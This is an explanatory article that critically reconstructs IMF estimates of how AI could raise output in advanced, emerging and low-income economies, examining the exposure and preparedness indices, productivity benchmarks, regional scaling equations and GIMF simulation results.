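# IMF estimates of how AI will affect growth in rich and poor countries

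## What the IMF is estimating and where its inputs come from

Since 2024, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors the world economy, have been estimating how much artificial intelligence (AI) could raise economic output and how unevenly rich and poor countries would share the gains. The central estimate, from Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) in *The Global Impact of AI*, is that AI would raise world output by between 1.3 and nearly 4 percent over ten years, with advanced economies gaining roughly twice as much as low-income countries.

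Calling these figures "IMF estimates" overstates how far the institution endorses them. The 2025 study is a working paper, a type of publication the IMF uses to invite comment on research in progress. Such papers carry a notice that the views are the authors' and not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. Most of the study's inputs come from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a staff discussion note published in January 2024 with the same notice. *Gen-AI* measured how far each country's jobs overlap with what AI can do, and how ready each country is to use it. The first growth figures followed in April 2024 in the World Economic Outlook, the IMF's flagship forecasting report, which is closer to an institutional view.

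The three publications also share authors. Longji Li, Giovanni Melina and Marina M. Tavares worked on both the staff note and the working paper, and Tavares also wrote the part of the World Economic Outlook that used the measures to estimate growth. The publications are successive stages of one line of work, so agreement between them is weak evidence that any of them is right.

### Productivity, levels and growth

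In the 2025 estimate, AI affects growth through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. A workshop's TFP rises if it makes more with the same machines and staff, but stays the same if it doubles its output by doubling both.

The IMF's economists took an interest in AI as a possible remedy for long-standing weak growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Li, Maggi and colleagues (2024), in Chapter 3 of the April 2024 World Economic Outlook, attributed more than half of the growth slowdown in advanced and emerging economies to TFP, and nearly all of it in low-income countries. Annual TFP growth there fell from 2 percent in 2001–07 to almost nothing after the pandemic. Without reforms or a boost from new technology, they projected world growth of 2.8 percent in 2030, down from an average of 3.8 percent in 2000–19, and this one-point gap is a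 useful benchmark for claims about AI and growth.

An estimate of AI's effect can refer to the level of output or to its growth rate. An economy with an output of 100 that grows by 2 percent a year without AI reaches 121.9 after ten years. If AI adds 0.3 percentage points to growth each year, it reaches 125.5. The growth effect is 0.3 points a year, and the level effect after ten years is 3 percent, so confusing the two would produce an error of about a factor of ten. If the extra growth then stops, the economy goes back to growing at 2 percent but stays 3 percent larger than it would have been without AI. The range of 1.3 to nearly 4 percent in the 2025 paper is a level effect, equivalent to between 0.1 and 0.4 points of extra growth a year for a decade.

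The comparison between rich and poor countries uses three groups: advanced economies, emerging markets and low-income countries. These groups are broader than their names suggest. In Cazzaniga and colleagues' country list, the emerging markets include India and Brazil but also Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The low-income group includes Bangladesh, Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam as well as Somalia and South Sudan, so an average for the group will fit few of its members well.

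### Exposure and complementarity

Exposure is the overlap between the abilities an occupation requires and what AI can do. The starting point is an index by the economists Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, who scored how closely ten applications of AI correspond to 52 human abilities. They then weighted each ability by its importance and complexity in each occupation. Cazzaniga and colleagues classed every occupation with a score above the median as "high exposure". They measured a country's exposure as the share of its workers in those occupations, using International Labour Organization data that sort employment into 72 occupational groups.

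By this measure, about 60 percent of employment in advanced economies is highly exposed to AI, compared with 40 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. Cerutti and colleagues, citing the same note, give 42 percent for emerging markets. The differences mostly reflect the kinds of jobs people do. The United Kingdom has many managers, professionals and clerks, while most Indian workers are in farming, crafts or low-skilled manual jobs.

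The exposure scores only compare occupations with one another, and no score corresponds to a given amount of work that AI could do. Because the cut-off is the median, an advance in AI that raised every occupation's score equally would leave all the national shares unchanged. An occupation just above the cut-off also counts as much as one far above it. The 60 percent therefore describes the mix of jobs in rich countries, not the share of work that AI can perform.

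Cazzaniga and colleagues also assume that people with the same job title do the same tasks everywhere, though they acknowledge that tasks can differ significantly between countries. This assumption matters a good deal for poor countries. Exposure also varies widely within each income group. They report that the share of employment in high-exposure jobs ranges from about 46 to 78 percent across advanced economies and from about 4 to 46 percent across low-income countries, so the most exposed low-income country roughly matches the least exposed advanced one.

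The staff note's second measure is complementarity, the likelihood that AI will support people in an occupation instead of taking over their tasks. It is needed because a high exposure score is consistent with either outcome. Complementarity is based on the skills a job requires and on its social and physical setting, including how serious the consequences of an error would be. Judges and clerical workers both have high exposure because AI handles text well. But societies are unlikely for now to let unsupervised software hand down rulings, so judges have high complementarity and clerical workers have low complementarity. These ratings rest on judgements about what people will accept, which could differ by country. For example, patients may welcome a medical consultation with an AI system where trained doctors are scarce, according to the staff note.

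Splitting the high-exposure jobs this way widens the gap between the groups, as the figures from Cazzaniga and colleagues show:

| Country group | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | All high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging markets | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

The share of jobs highly exposed to AI is a little over twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries, but the share of jobs in which AI is likely to assist the worker is more than three times as large.

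### The AI Preparedness Index

Exposure describes how AI could affect a country's jobs. The staff note's AI Preparedness Index is meant to capture the other factors that determine whether firms and workers can use it. The index now covers 174 countries, with data as of 2023, and has four components: digital infrastructure; human capital and labour market policies; innovation and economic integration; and regulation and ethics.

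The technical documentation, the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, lists the indicators behind each component. They include internet users per 100 inhabitants, the number of science and engineering graduates, spending on research, average tariffs and, less obviously, fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the post. To make such different things comparable, the compilers put each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1:

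(country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If internet use ranged from 10 to 100 users per 100 inhabitants, a country with 55 would score 0.5. The compilers average the indicators within each component, then average the four components.

On the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, Singapore scores 0.80, the United States 0.77, China 0.64, India 0.49 and Nigeria 0.34. The scores for Singapore and India appear in IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, and those for China and Nigeria in The Guardian Nigeria's *IMF scores Nigeria low in AI Preparedness Index*. Both articles list the United States at 0.77, but IndiaAI's lists China at 0.63.

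The score combines official statistics, surveys of hard data and surveys of opinion. The opinion surveys matter most in the regulation component, which makes up a quarter of the score and consists entirely of perceptions of whether the legal system adapts to digital business and how effective and accountable the government is. Digital infrastructure has ten indicators, eight of them from surveys of hard data. If the entries within each component are weighted equally, one perception of the legal system counts about five times as much as broadband subscriptions. Combining the indicators with a different statistical method, principal component analysis, gave equivalent results, so the averaging is probably not the main worry.

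The choice of indicators is harder to defend, because nobody yet knows which institutions an economy needs to use AI widely. The IMF acknowledges this and advises users to treat the index as indicative and not to rank countries by it. None of the indicators measures electricity supply, data centres or actual use of AI. Since a revision in December 2024, nine economies, including Afghanistan, Somalia and Taiwan, have had no overall score because too few indicators were available.

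The preparedness index also looks much like a measure of general development. Mandon (2025), in the World Bank working paper *Beyond the AI Divide*, tested 67 historical, political and economic variables to see which best predicted a country's score. Life expectancy in 1960 was the best predictor, followed by the country's record of openness to trade, while revolutions and coups predicted lower scores. Rich and stable countries may well be better placed to use AI, so these correlations don't make the index wrong. But they mean that any calculation in which a higher score brings a larger gain, as in the IMF's 2025 paper, will tend to favour countries that are already rich.

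### The first growth estimate

Tavares used these measures to estimate AI's effect on growth in Box 3.3 of the World Economic Outlook chapter by Li and colleagues. The estimate comes from a model of the United Kingdom, which has high exposure to AI and good data on what households own.

In the model, firms produce output by completing tasks, and either workers or capital can do each task. AI allows capital to take over some tasks from workers. It also shifts demand towards occupations with high complementarity and, in the most favourable scenario, makes the people in those occupations more productive. Cazzaniga and colleagues had described the same simulations a few months earlier. They assumed that firms adopt AI to its full potential and that labour's share of national income falls by 5.5 percentage points, in line with the change in the UK between 1980 and 2014.

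With high complementarity, UK output ends up almost 10 percent higher once the economy has fully adjusted. Adding the productivity boost brings the gain to 16 percent. These are long-run effects on the level of output, though most of the gain arrives in the first decade. Total factor productivity (TFP) rises only slightly in the first scenario and by almost 4 percent in the second. Much of the remaining gain comes from capital deepening, an increase in capital per worker.

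Complementarity barely affects the total gain, which is also almost 10 percent in the staff note's low-complementarity scenario. It does change who receives the gain. With high complementarity and no productivity boost, the incomes of low earners fall by 2 percent, while those of top earners rise by almost 8 percent.

Tavares put the UK's productivity gains at 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year. Output gains of almost 10 and 16 percent, spread over ten years, come to about the same rates, so "productivity" here seems to mean output per worker, not TFP. The upper figure is also closer to an assumption than a finding, because Cazzaniga and colleagues chose the size of the productivity boost so that workers' productivity would grow close to 1.5 percentage points a year faster for a decade. That value was at the lower end of what firm-level studies suggested. The model shows how such a boost would affect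 the economy but doesn't test whether AI will produce one.

Tavares estimated that many emerging and developing economies could gain less than half as much as the UK. She cited their weaker preparedness, but attributed the difference largely to their smaller share of workers in jobs with both high exposure and high complementarity. That explanation is reasonable for the 16 percent scenario, where the boost comes mainly through those jobs, but less clearly right for the 10 percent scenario, where complementarity hardly changes total output.

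For the world as a whole, the box gives a range of 0.1 to 0.8 percent a year over a decade, which Li and colleagues treat as an addition to global growth. Compounded, that would raise world output by roughly 1 to 8 percent, a range that contains all of the later 2025 range. The low end must assume much weaker adoption than the UK model does, because advanced economies produce well over a third of world output, and if all of them gained even 0.9 percent a year, they alone would add more than 0.3 points to world growth. According to the chapter, the result depends on how widely firms adopt AI and whether it replaces or assists workers. At the top of the range, AI would make up most of the missing percentage point of growth, but at the bottom it would make up very little of it. Li and colleagues expected more, about 1.2 points, from ambitious reforms that move labour and capital to more productive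 firms.

In Box 3.2 of the same chapter, Gabriela Cugat and Carlos van Hombeeck estimated how the uneven gains would affect the income gap between countries. They compared each country's income per head at the start of a five-year period with its growth over the following years. If poorer countries grow faster, incomes converge. That happened between 2008 and 2019, but it stopped after the pandemic, and the IMF's projections showed no convergence in the medium term even without AI. When Cugat and van Hombeeck added the AI effects from Box 3.3, the gap widened. That result follows more or less directly from giving poorer countries smaller gains, so it should not count as separate evidence that AI favours rich countries.

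The UK model also covers only one economy. Cazzaniga and colleagues suggested that researchers could use a version with several countries to study whether AI would draw capital from poorer economies into richer ones. For the 2025 estimate, Cerutti and colleagues used a different IMF model, in which regions trade with each other and borrow from a common pool of savings.

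## How each region is assigned a productivity gain

The IMF's 2025 estimate uses the Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal model (GIMF). The modellers must supply a productivity shock for each region, because GIMF can't calculate how much AI raises productivity. The shock is the rise in total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years that they attribute to AI. Cerutti and colleagues start with the shock for a benchmark country and scale it for every other region by exposure, preparedness and access to AI technology. Much of the estimated gap between rich and poor countries therefore comes from these inputs.

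### Choosing the benchmark

Economists who use the same formula have reached benchmarks that differ by a factor of ten. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, put the TFP gain at no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, arrived at 0.68 percentage points a year, or 6.8 percent over the decade. Both estimates multiply four numbers:

TFP gain over ten years = share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where AI is profitable × saving in labour costs × labour's share of total costs

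The formula follows from Hulten's theorem, which implies that a small cost saving in one activity raises an economy's productivity in proportion to that activity's weight. Labour's share matters because wages are only part of the cost of a task. If wages make up 57 percent of that cost, a 27 percent saving on wages cuts the total by about 15 percent.

The two calculations are:

Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7 percent

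Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8 percent

Aghion and Bunel took the 0.57 from Acemoglu because they found no better figure. Cerutti and colleagues omit the 0.57 when they describe the two estimates, so multiplying the inputs in their paper gives 1.2 and 12 percent.

The estimates differ most on exposure, by a factor of three. Acemoglu's 20 percent is the share of the wage bill that goes to work in which AI could affect more than half of the activities. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the same formula with a similar cut-off, so it doesn't count a job where AI could do 40 percent of the work. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from an IMF exposure study that describes the mix of jobs, not the share of tasks AI could perform, so the higher estimate has weak support on exposure. The 60 percent figure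 also isn't independent of the IMF's own work.

Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on profitability. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, which found that at current costs AI would pay for itself in only that share of the tasks it could do. Using the figure for a whole decade implies that AI won't get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel let computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the profitable share to about half within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80 percent. Both estimates still rest on computer vision, which is a narrow basis for them.

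The estimates of labour cost savings come from a few experiments on people doing office work. Acemoglu averaged two of them, on analysts and customer service staff, to get 27 percent. Aghion and Bunel added a third, in which programmers' productivity rose by 55.8 percent, and got 40 percent. Acemoglu considers even the lower figure generous, because the early experiments involved tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. When he allows for harder tasks, his estimate of the overall productivity gain falls below 0.53 percent.

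Neither calculation includes AI's effect on research. Aghion and Bunel say that if AI helps people produce new ideas, it could raise the growth rate permanently, so the gain could exceed 6.8 percent. The 2025 working paper treats AI as a standard technology shock, but the IMF's 2026 *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI* cites faster research and development as one reason not to.

### The IMF's choice

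Cerutti and colleagues used simulations of the United Kingdom in which TFP rises by 1.3 to 3.4 percent over ten years, and rescaled these figures to 1.5 and 4.3 percent for the United States. The lower U.S. figure is about twice Acemoglu's estimate, and the higher one is well below Aghion and Bunel's.

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) describes the UK model in detail. The model's main version assumes the same 5.5-point shift of national income from workers to capital as the staff note. Rockall and colleagues chose that figure because nobody knows the true one, and because it allows a direct comparison with earlier automation. In the tasks that shift, labour costs 1.3 times as much as capital. As a rough check, multiplying 5.5 percent of the economy by a saving of about 26 percent (the natural logarithm of 1.3) gives 1.4 percent, the TFP gain they report.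 When they let firms choose how much AI to adopt, the gain is 1.7 percent.

The low benchmark is therefore close to Acemoglu's calculation, except that it assumes AI affects 5.5 percent of the economy, while his inputs imply about 2.6 percent. The larger share comes from assuming that AI will repeat a particular historical episode. The high benchmark appears to correspond to the most favourable scenario of Cazzaniga and colleagues, which assumes a productivity boost. Neither benchmark measures the effect AI has had so far.

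The ten-year horizon is also questionable. Rockall and colleagues compare the economy of 2014 with the fully adjusted economy of 2048. In the staff note's simulations, most of the output gain comes in the first decade, which offers some support for a shorter horizon. But if a gain of 1.4 percent were spread evenly over those 34 years, each decade would gain only about 0.4 percent, less than Acemoglu expects. Aghion and Bunel point out that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity because factories first had to reorganise around it.

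Scaling the UK figures to the United States should multiply both by the same ratio, but the low one rises by about 15 percent and the high one by about 26 percent, a difference that rounding can only just explain. It is also unclear whether the US figures should be higher than the UK ones. Aghion and Bunel, citing the IMF's exposure study, give exposure of about 60 percent for the United States and 68 percent for the UK. Combined with preparedness scores of 0.77 and 0.73, those exposures would put the low and high US figures at about 1.2 and 3.2 percent, slightly below the UK ones. Cerutti and colleagues instead find that the United States is the most exposed of their regions, but they include the UK in a group of other advanced economies and give no separate exposure figure for it.

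The high benchmark, about 0.4 percentage points a year for the United States, looks at least plausible by historical standards. Cerutti and colleagues cite an estimate that information technology contributed 0.47 points a year to American TFP growth between 1995 and 2006.

### From the benchmark to the regions

To get from the benchmark to other regions, Cerutti and colleagues use two equations. The first sets the shock for a region as a whole:

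Region's shock = (region's preparedness × region's exposure) / (benchmark country's preparedness × benchmark country's exposure) × region's access × benchmark shock

The second divides that shock among the sectors of the region's economy:

Sector's shock = (sector's exposure / region's exposure) × region's shock

The model has three sectors. The AI-intensive sector contains highly exposed industries that trade across borders, such as finance, telecommunications, computers and pharmaceuticals. The tradable sector covers most other manufacturing, farming and mining, and the non-tradable sector includes construction, schools and hospitals. In low-income countries, 72 percent of workers in the AI-intensive sector are in highly exposed occupations, compared with 47 percent in the non-tradable sector and 17 percent in the tradable one. In the United States, the shares are 85, 67 and 43 percent.

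The preparedness score, by contrast, is the same for every sector in a region, so a bank in Lagos gets the same downward adjustment as a village school in the same region.

The shocks below show how large the differences are. They are reconstructed from the paper's inputs using the first equation, and Cerutti and colleagues did not publish them. The calculation uses the United States as the benchmark, weights each sector's exposure by its share of the region's value added, and sets access to 1 everywhere.

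| Region | Exposure | Preparedness | Shock relative to US | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.77 | 100% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.55 | 0.73 | 79% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.58 | 0.68 | 78% | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| China | 0.41 | 0.64 | 52% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Emerging markets: Latin America, Middle East, Africa | 0.42 | 0.50 | 41% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
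| Emerging markets: Asia, Russia | 0.37 | 0.50 | 36% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Low-income countries | 0.39 | 0.35 | 27% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

For low-income countries, the calculation starts with exposure. The tradable sector produces 36.5 percent of value added, the non-tradable sector 51.6 percent and the AI-intensive sector 11.9 percent:

0.365 × 0.17 + 0.516 × 0.47 + 0.119 × 0.72 = 0.39

Multiplying by preparedness and dividing by the American figures gives the relative shock:

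(0.35 × 0.39) / (0.77 × 0.66) = 0.27

In the high case, 27 percent of 4.3 is about 1.2 percent over ten years.

If low-income countries had American preparedness but kept their own mix of jobs, and so their own exposure to AI, their productivity gain would still be only 59 percent of the American one. It would be 45 percent if they had American exposure but kept their own preparedness. Preparedness accounts for somewhat more of the gap than exposure.

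Weighting by employment would lower low-income countries' exposure score, because most of their workers have jobs with little exposure. Using the staff note's national exposure figures, 26 percent for low-income countries and 60 percent for advanced economies, would make the low-income shock about 20 percent of the American one, or a little over 0.8 percent in the high case. Cerutti and colleagues also give two preparedness scores for low-income countries, 0.35 in one place and 0.38 in another. Using the higher score would raise the low-income shock from 27 to 29 percent of the American one.

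The reconstructed shocks are probably a little too high. In the high case, the shocks in the table average about 3.0 percent when weighted by each region's share of world output, while Cerutti and colleagues report a world TFP gain of 2.4 percent after ten years. The difference could come from the weights or from gains that arrive after the tenth year.

Comparing regions one sector at a time avoids the weighting problem, because a region's overall exposure cancels out when the two equations are combined. The productivity gain for low-income countries is 18 percent of the US gain in the tradable sector, 32 percent in the non-tradable sector and 39 percent in the AI-intensive sector. The model therefore gives poor countries their largest relative disadvantage in farming and manufacturing, where many of their people work.

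The 2025 model also defines "low-income countries" more narrowly than the staff note does. The group consists of Bangladesh, Cambodia, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Laos, Myanmar, Nigeria and Senegal, which together produce 1.5 percent of world output. Most other poor countries fall into a residual group, the "rest of the world", which produces 5.5 percent. Cerutti and colleagues give that group the exposure and preparedness values of the eight low-income countries, so the model uses no exposure or preparedness data specific to Somalia or South Sudan.

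### Does it make sense to multiply?

Multiplying exposure by preparedness is reasonable because exposure represents the work that AI could affect, and preparedness represents how much of that potential a country can realise. A well-run country with few exposed jobs would gain little, and so would a country with many exposed jobs and no internet.

The first equation treats a country that scores 0.35 on the preparedness index as 45 percent as able to use AI as one that scores 0.77. The index doesn't support that reading, because its zero point is the worst value recorded for each indicator, which need not mean that a country can't use AI at all. Adding 0.2 to every score would leave the ranking and the differences between countries unchanged, yet it would raise the low-income shock from 27 to about 33 percent of the American one. The choice to multiply the two ratios, 59 and 45 percent, matters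 even more, since averaging them would give 52 percent. Cerutti and colleagues offer no evidence that the product fits better than the average.

Two other studies suggest that the relationship may not be proportional. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, a later IMF paper by Bellon, Deb and colleagues, models how regulation and skills affect firms' decisions to adopt AI. It estimates that halving regulatory constraints and expanding the supply of AI skills could together raise the UK's output gains by two thirds. Under the 2025 equation, even a perfect preparedness score would raise the UK's productivity shock by only 37 percent. The first figure measures output and the second TFP, but the comparison suggests that the equation could understate what reforms can achieve.

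The other study, a forthcoming one that Cerutti and colleagues cite, applies Acemoglu's adoption rates and cost savings to Europe's economic structure and finds a productivity gain of about 0.8 percent over five years. Scaling Acemoglu's American estimate by the ratio in the table would give Europe less than 0.6 percent over ten years. The comparison is imperfect because the periods differ, but it doesn't support the idea that Europe should gain about a fifth less than the United States.

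The benchmark also carries over the UK simulations' assumption that AI saves money by replacing expensive labour. Rockall and colleagues note that firms in countries with cheaper labour may prefer to keep using people even where machines could do the work. The first equation has no term for wages, so it could overstate the gains in poor countries for this reason, even if it understates them for other reasons.

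### Exposure and preparedness as inputs

Counting exposed jobs leaves out gains that come through machines. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge this for China, where relatively few factory workers are in exposed occupations but AI could improve the robots they work alongside. If exposure in China's tradable sector rose from 0.30 to the American level of 0.43, China's shock in the high case would rise only from 2.2 to 2.4 percent. The same correction would raise the shock in low-income countries proportionally more, from 27 to 33 percent of the American one, because their tradable sector is larger and starts from an exposure of 0.17. The true correction could be larger, since measures based on occupations cannot show how much AI would improve the machines themselves.

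The equations also leave out complementarity, the likelihood that AI will assist people in a job, so a clerk and a judge count equally. Counting only jobs with high complementarity would have widened the gap between rich and poor countries.

The preparedness index tracks general development so closely that it is hard to tell which of the two is raising a region's assigned gain. Some individual scores also seem doubtful. Russia (0.56) and Kazakhstan (0.55) rank above India (0.49), despite India's very large software industry. Errors like this may partly cancel out in regional averages, but a bias towards rich countries would not.

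*AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), a paper published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also concludes that poorer countries risk gaining less. It attributes this to their small knowledge-intensive service industries, weak digital infrastructure, low skills and limited financing. The IMF's measures capture much the same factors. The paper therefore gives some support for a smaller gain in poor countries, but not for the specific figure of 27 percent.

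### Access to AI

Cerutti and colleagues assume the last input, access to chips, data and AI technology, rather than measuring it. In the baseline scenario they set it to 1 in every region, so Nigeria has the same access as the United States. In a second scenario they reduce it to 0.5 for low-income countries and for emerging markets other than China, to represent export restrictions and shortages of computing power. This halves the shock, lowering the low-income figure in the high case from about 1.2 to 0.6 percent. They give no evidence for choosing 0.5 rather than, say, 0.3 or 0.8.

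Whether 1 or 0.5 is closer to the truth depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a May 2025 summary of their paper, Cerutti and colleagues wrote that open-source models could lower barriers for developing countries, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek's efficient models as grounds for optimism. In the working paper, they described how DeepSeek and Alibaba had narrowed the gap with American models despite export controls, partly through cheaper training methods.

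If open-weight models stay close to the best closed ones, access to the models themselves will be nearer to 1 than to 0.5. Running them still takes computing power, either in the country or rented from data centres abroad. Poor countries could have good access to models but not to chips, and a single number can't represent both.

The scenario's treatment of China is also debatable. China is the only emerging market whose access stays at 1, even though the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to it since October 2022. Cerutti and colleagues point to China's own chip factories, data centres and data. These are a reason to give China a higher value than other emerging markets, but not necessarily full access. Setting China's access to 0.5 would cut its shock in the high case from 2.2 to 1.1 percent.

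If restrictions on China slowed Chinese developers, firms in low-income countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models would have to wait longer for better ones. The first equation leaves out this effect because it sets each region's access separately.

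## From productivity gains to output: the simulations and their results

When AI makes firms more productive, they also invest more, so output can rise by more than productivity does. Cerutti and colleagues use the IMF's GIMF model to estimate this extra output and how trade spreads the gains between regions. The IMF uses GIMF, which it did not build for AI, to analyse policies and risks and to monitor its members' economies. *The Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal Model (GIMF)* (Laxton, Mursula and colleagues, 2010) sets out the model's structure, and *Getting to Know GIMF* (Anderson, Hunt and colleagues, 2013) documents how it responds to a wide range of fiscal, monetary and supply shocks.

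The version in the 2025 paper has eight regions, including the rest of the world, and each region has the three sectors used to assign the shocks. Firms in the AI-intensive sector buy components and services from one another across borders, so a productivity gain in one region can lower costs in the others.

### From a productivity shock to output

In the high benchmark, AI raises American TFP by 4.3 percent over ten years. New equipment then earns more, so firms want more of it. Because firms in GIMF look ahead, they start investing before the whole gain has arrived. They expand gradually, since rapid investment is costly and they have to borrow some of the money. As equipment accumulates, each worker produces more and employers bid up wages. Workers move freely between sectors in the model, so wages also rise in sectors where AI does little.

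Higher incomes then raise demand. Some households spend part of their expected gains early, while others spend whatever they earn. Part of the extra spending goes on imports, including machinery, and American products become cheaper for foreign buyers. Governments adjust their budgets to keep debt under control, and central banks raise interest rates when they forecast too much inflation. All regions draw on the same pool of savings, so an investment boom in one region also pushes up interest rates in the rest.

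In the high case, world TFP rises by 1.8 percent after five years and 2.4 percent after ten, while world output rises by 2.4 percent and then nearly 4 percent. Output rises by about 1.3 percent for each 1 percent rise in TFP after five years, and by about 1.6 percent after ten. The ratio grows because capital takes time to build up.

The step from world productivity to world output is one of the safer parts of the IMF estimate, because these ratios are typical. In a simple textbook growth model where labour receives 60 percent of income, a 1 percent rise in TFP eventually raises output by about 1.7 percent (1 / 0.6). *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the OECD and Harvard, doesn't simulate investment and instead multiplies its productivity gains by 1.5.

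### The ten-year results

The table shows how much higher output would be after ten years than without AI, if every region had full access to the technology.

| Region | Share of world output | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 100% | nearly 4% | 1.3% |
| United States | 25.1% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 17.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 18.2% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
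| China | 16.8% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets: Latin America, Middle East, Africa | 7.1% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging markets: Asia, Russia | 8.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 1.5% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 5.5% | 2.2% | 0.7% |

These numbers are not fully consistent within the paper. The introduction gives the American gains as 5.6 and 1.9 percent, but the results section gives 5.4 and 1.8, and Cerutti and colleagues repeated the 5.4 in their May 2025 summary. Weighting the regional gains by output also gives a world gain of about 4.2 percent in the high case, slightly more than the "nearly 4" they report. Neither discrepancy changes the overall picture, but both are reasons not to rely heavily on the decimals.

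A more important problem is the abstract's claim that the impact in advanced economies "could be more than double" that in low-income countries. In the table, the American gain is exactly twice the low-income one, and the gains in the other two advanced regions are only 1.6 to 1.7 times as large. Only comparisons with the rest of the world give ratios above two. If that region, which Cerutti and colleagues describe as mainly low-income countries, is counted as low-income, the claim narrowly holds, since the output-weighted average gain is 4.9 percent in the advanced regions and 2.3 percent in the two poorest ones. The introduction's wording, "up to twice", fits the table better.

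Gains that differ by a factor of two also change relative incomes less than one might expect. In the high case, the ratio of American to low-income output grows by

1.054 / 1.027 = 1.026

or about 2.6 percent in ten years. If American income per head were 40 times that of a poor country, AI would raise the ratio to about 41. The poor country could cancel the effect by growing about a quarter of a percentage point a year faster for a decade. In the low case, the ratio grows by only 0.9 percent. The absolute gap is another matter, because with a starting ratio of 40, the average American would gain 80 times as much in money as the average person in the poor country.

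### What poor countries gain from abroad

The gap between rich and poor countries is much narrower for output gains than for productivity gains. Low-income countries get about 27 percent of the American productivity gain but 50 percent of the American output gain. Some mechanism in GIMF accounts for a good part of the difference. Trade is the most likely one, since exports are 33 percent of output in the low-income group, compared with 11 percent in the United States.

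The limited-access scenario in Cerutti and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the gains that come from abroad, which they don't separate out. The scenario halves the productivity shock in low-income countries and in emerging markets other than China. Output there is about 1 percentage point lower than in the high-case baseline, while output in advanced economies and China barely changes. The losses are larger in the emerging markets, which had more to lose because of their higher exposure and preparedness.

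The American gain becomes more than three times the low-income one, so the low-income gain falls below about 1.8 percent. Halving low-income countries' own productivity shock therefore reduces their 2.7 percent gain by roughly 0.9 to 1 percentage point. By extension, the whole shock accounts for about 1.8 to 2 points, and the remaining 0.7 to 0.9 points presumably come from trade with regions where AI has raised productivity more. This calculation is approximate, partly because the restrictions also weaken the emerging markets that low-income countries trade with.

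Filippucci and colleagues give reasons to think that poor countries would gain less than this from AI adoption abroad. They used a trade model with much more industry detail, covering the OECD and G20 economies, to estimate the effect on each country if it alone failed to adopt AI. The median OECD country would gain only about 0.03 percentage points of income growth a year, or 0.3 percent over the decade. Its people would benefit from cheaper imports, but its firms would lose sales to more productive foreign competitors. In most countries, the lost sales would almost cancel the benefit of cheaper imports.

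The comparison is not exact, since low-income countries in the IMF baseline do adopt AI and so should lose less business. When all countries adopt AI in the model by Filippucci and colleagues, cheaper imports provide up to half of the total gain in Central and Eastern Europe and even more in Latin America. But their result suggests that poor countries can't rely on gains from trade if they fall far behind in adopting AI.

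Trade could also help by spreading knowledge, a channel that the IMF's fixed productivity shocks leave out. Filippucci and colleagues tested the idea that firms learn to use AI from foreign suppliers. This learning made little difference when they set its strength to match patent evidence. When they made it about six times stronger, Mexico's gain tripled because of its close trade links with the United States, but most countries still gained little. They chose the stronger setting as an illustration, so the result for Mexico is not a forecast.

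The composition of a region's economy matters too. The rest of the world has nearly the same productivity shock as the low-income group, about 26 percent of the American one, yet its output rises by 2.2 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for the low-income group. Cerutti and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may be because AI-intensive exports are worth only 1.2 percent of the region's output, less than half the figure for the low-income group.

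### Can better preparedness close the gap?

In the enhanced-preparedness scenario, reforms raise each group's preparedness to the level of its best performer. The preparedness index rises from 0.50 to 0.63 in the Asian emerging-market group, from 0.50 to 0.59 in the other emerging-market group, and from 0.38 to 0.48 in low-income countries and the rest of the world. Output increases, particularly in the AI-intensive sector, but large differences between regions remain.

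A region's productivity shock is proportional to its preparedness, so these reforms raise the shocks by only 18 to 26 percent. A 26 percent increase takes the low-income shock from 27 to about 34 percent of the American one. If the original shock is worth about 2 points of output, the reforms add roughly half a point. To match the American shock with their current mix of jobs, low-income countries would need a preparedness score of about 1.3, but the index's maximum is 1. Both emerging-market groups would also need scores above 1. Under this equation, no preparedness reform could close the gap unless the mix of jobs also changed.

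The low-income figures in this scenario are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The scenario starts from the higher of the paper's two preparedness scores for the group. Starting from the lower one, 0.35, would make the improvement 37 percent. The target of 0.48 is odd as well, because the best score among the eight low-income countries in the model is Senegal's 0.40. Raising the group only to Senegal's level would improve its score by 5 to 14 percent, depending on the starting point. Vietnam scores 0.48, and Cazzaniga and colleagues class it as a low-income country, but the 2025 model places it among the emerging markets. If the target came from Vietnam, the scenario assumes a considerably larger improvement for low-income countries than its description implies.

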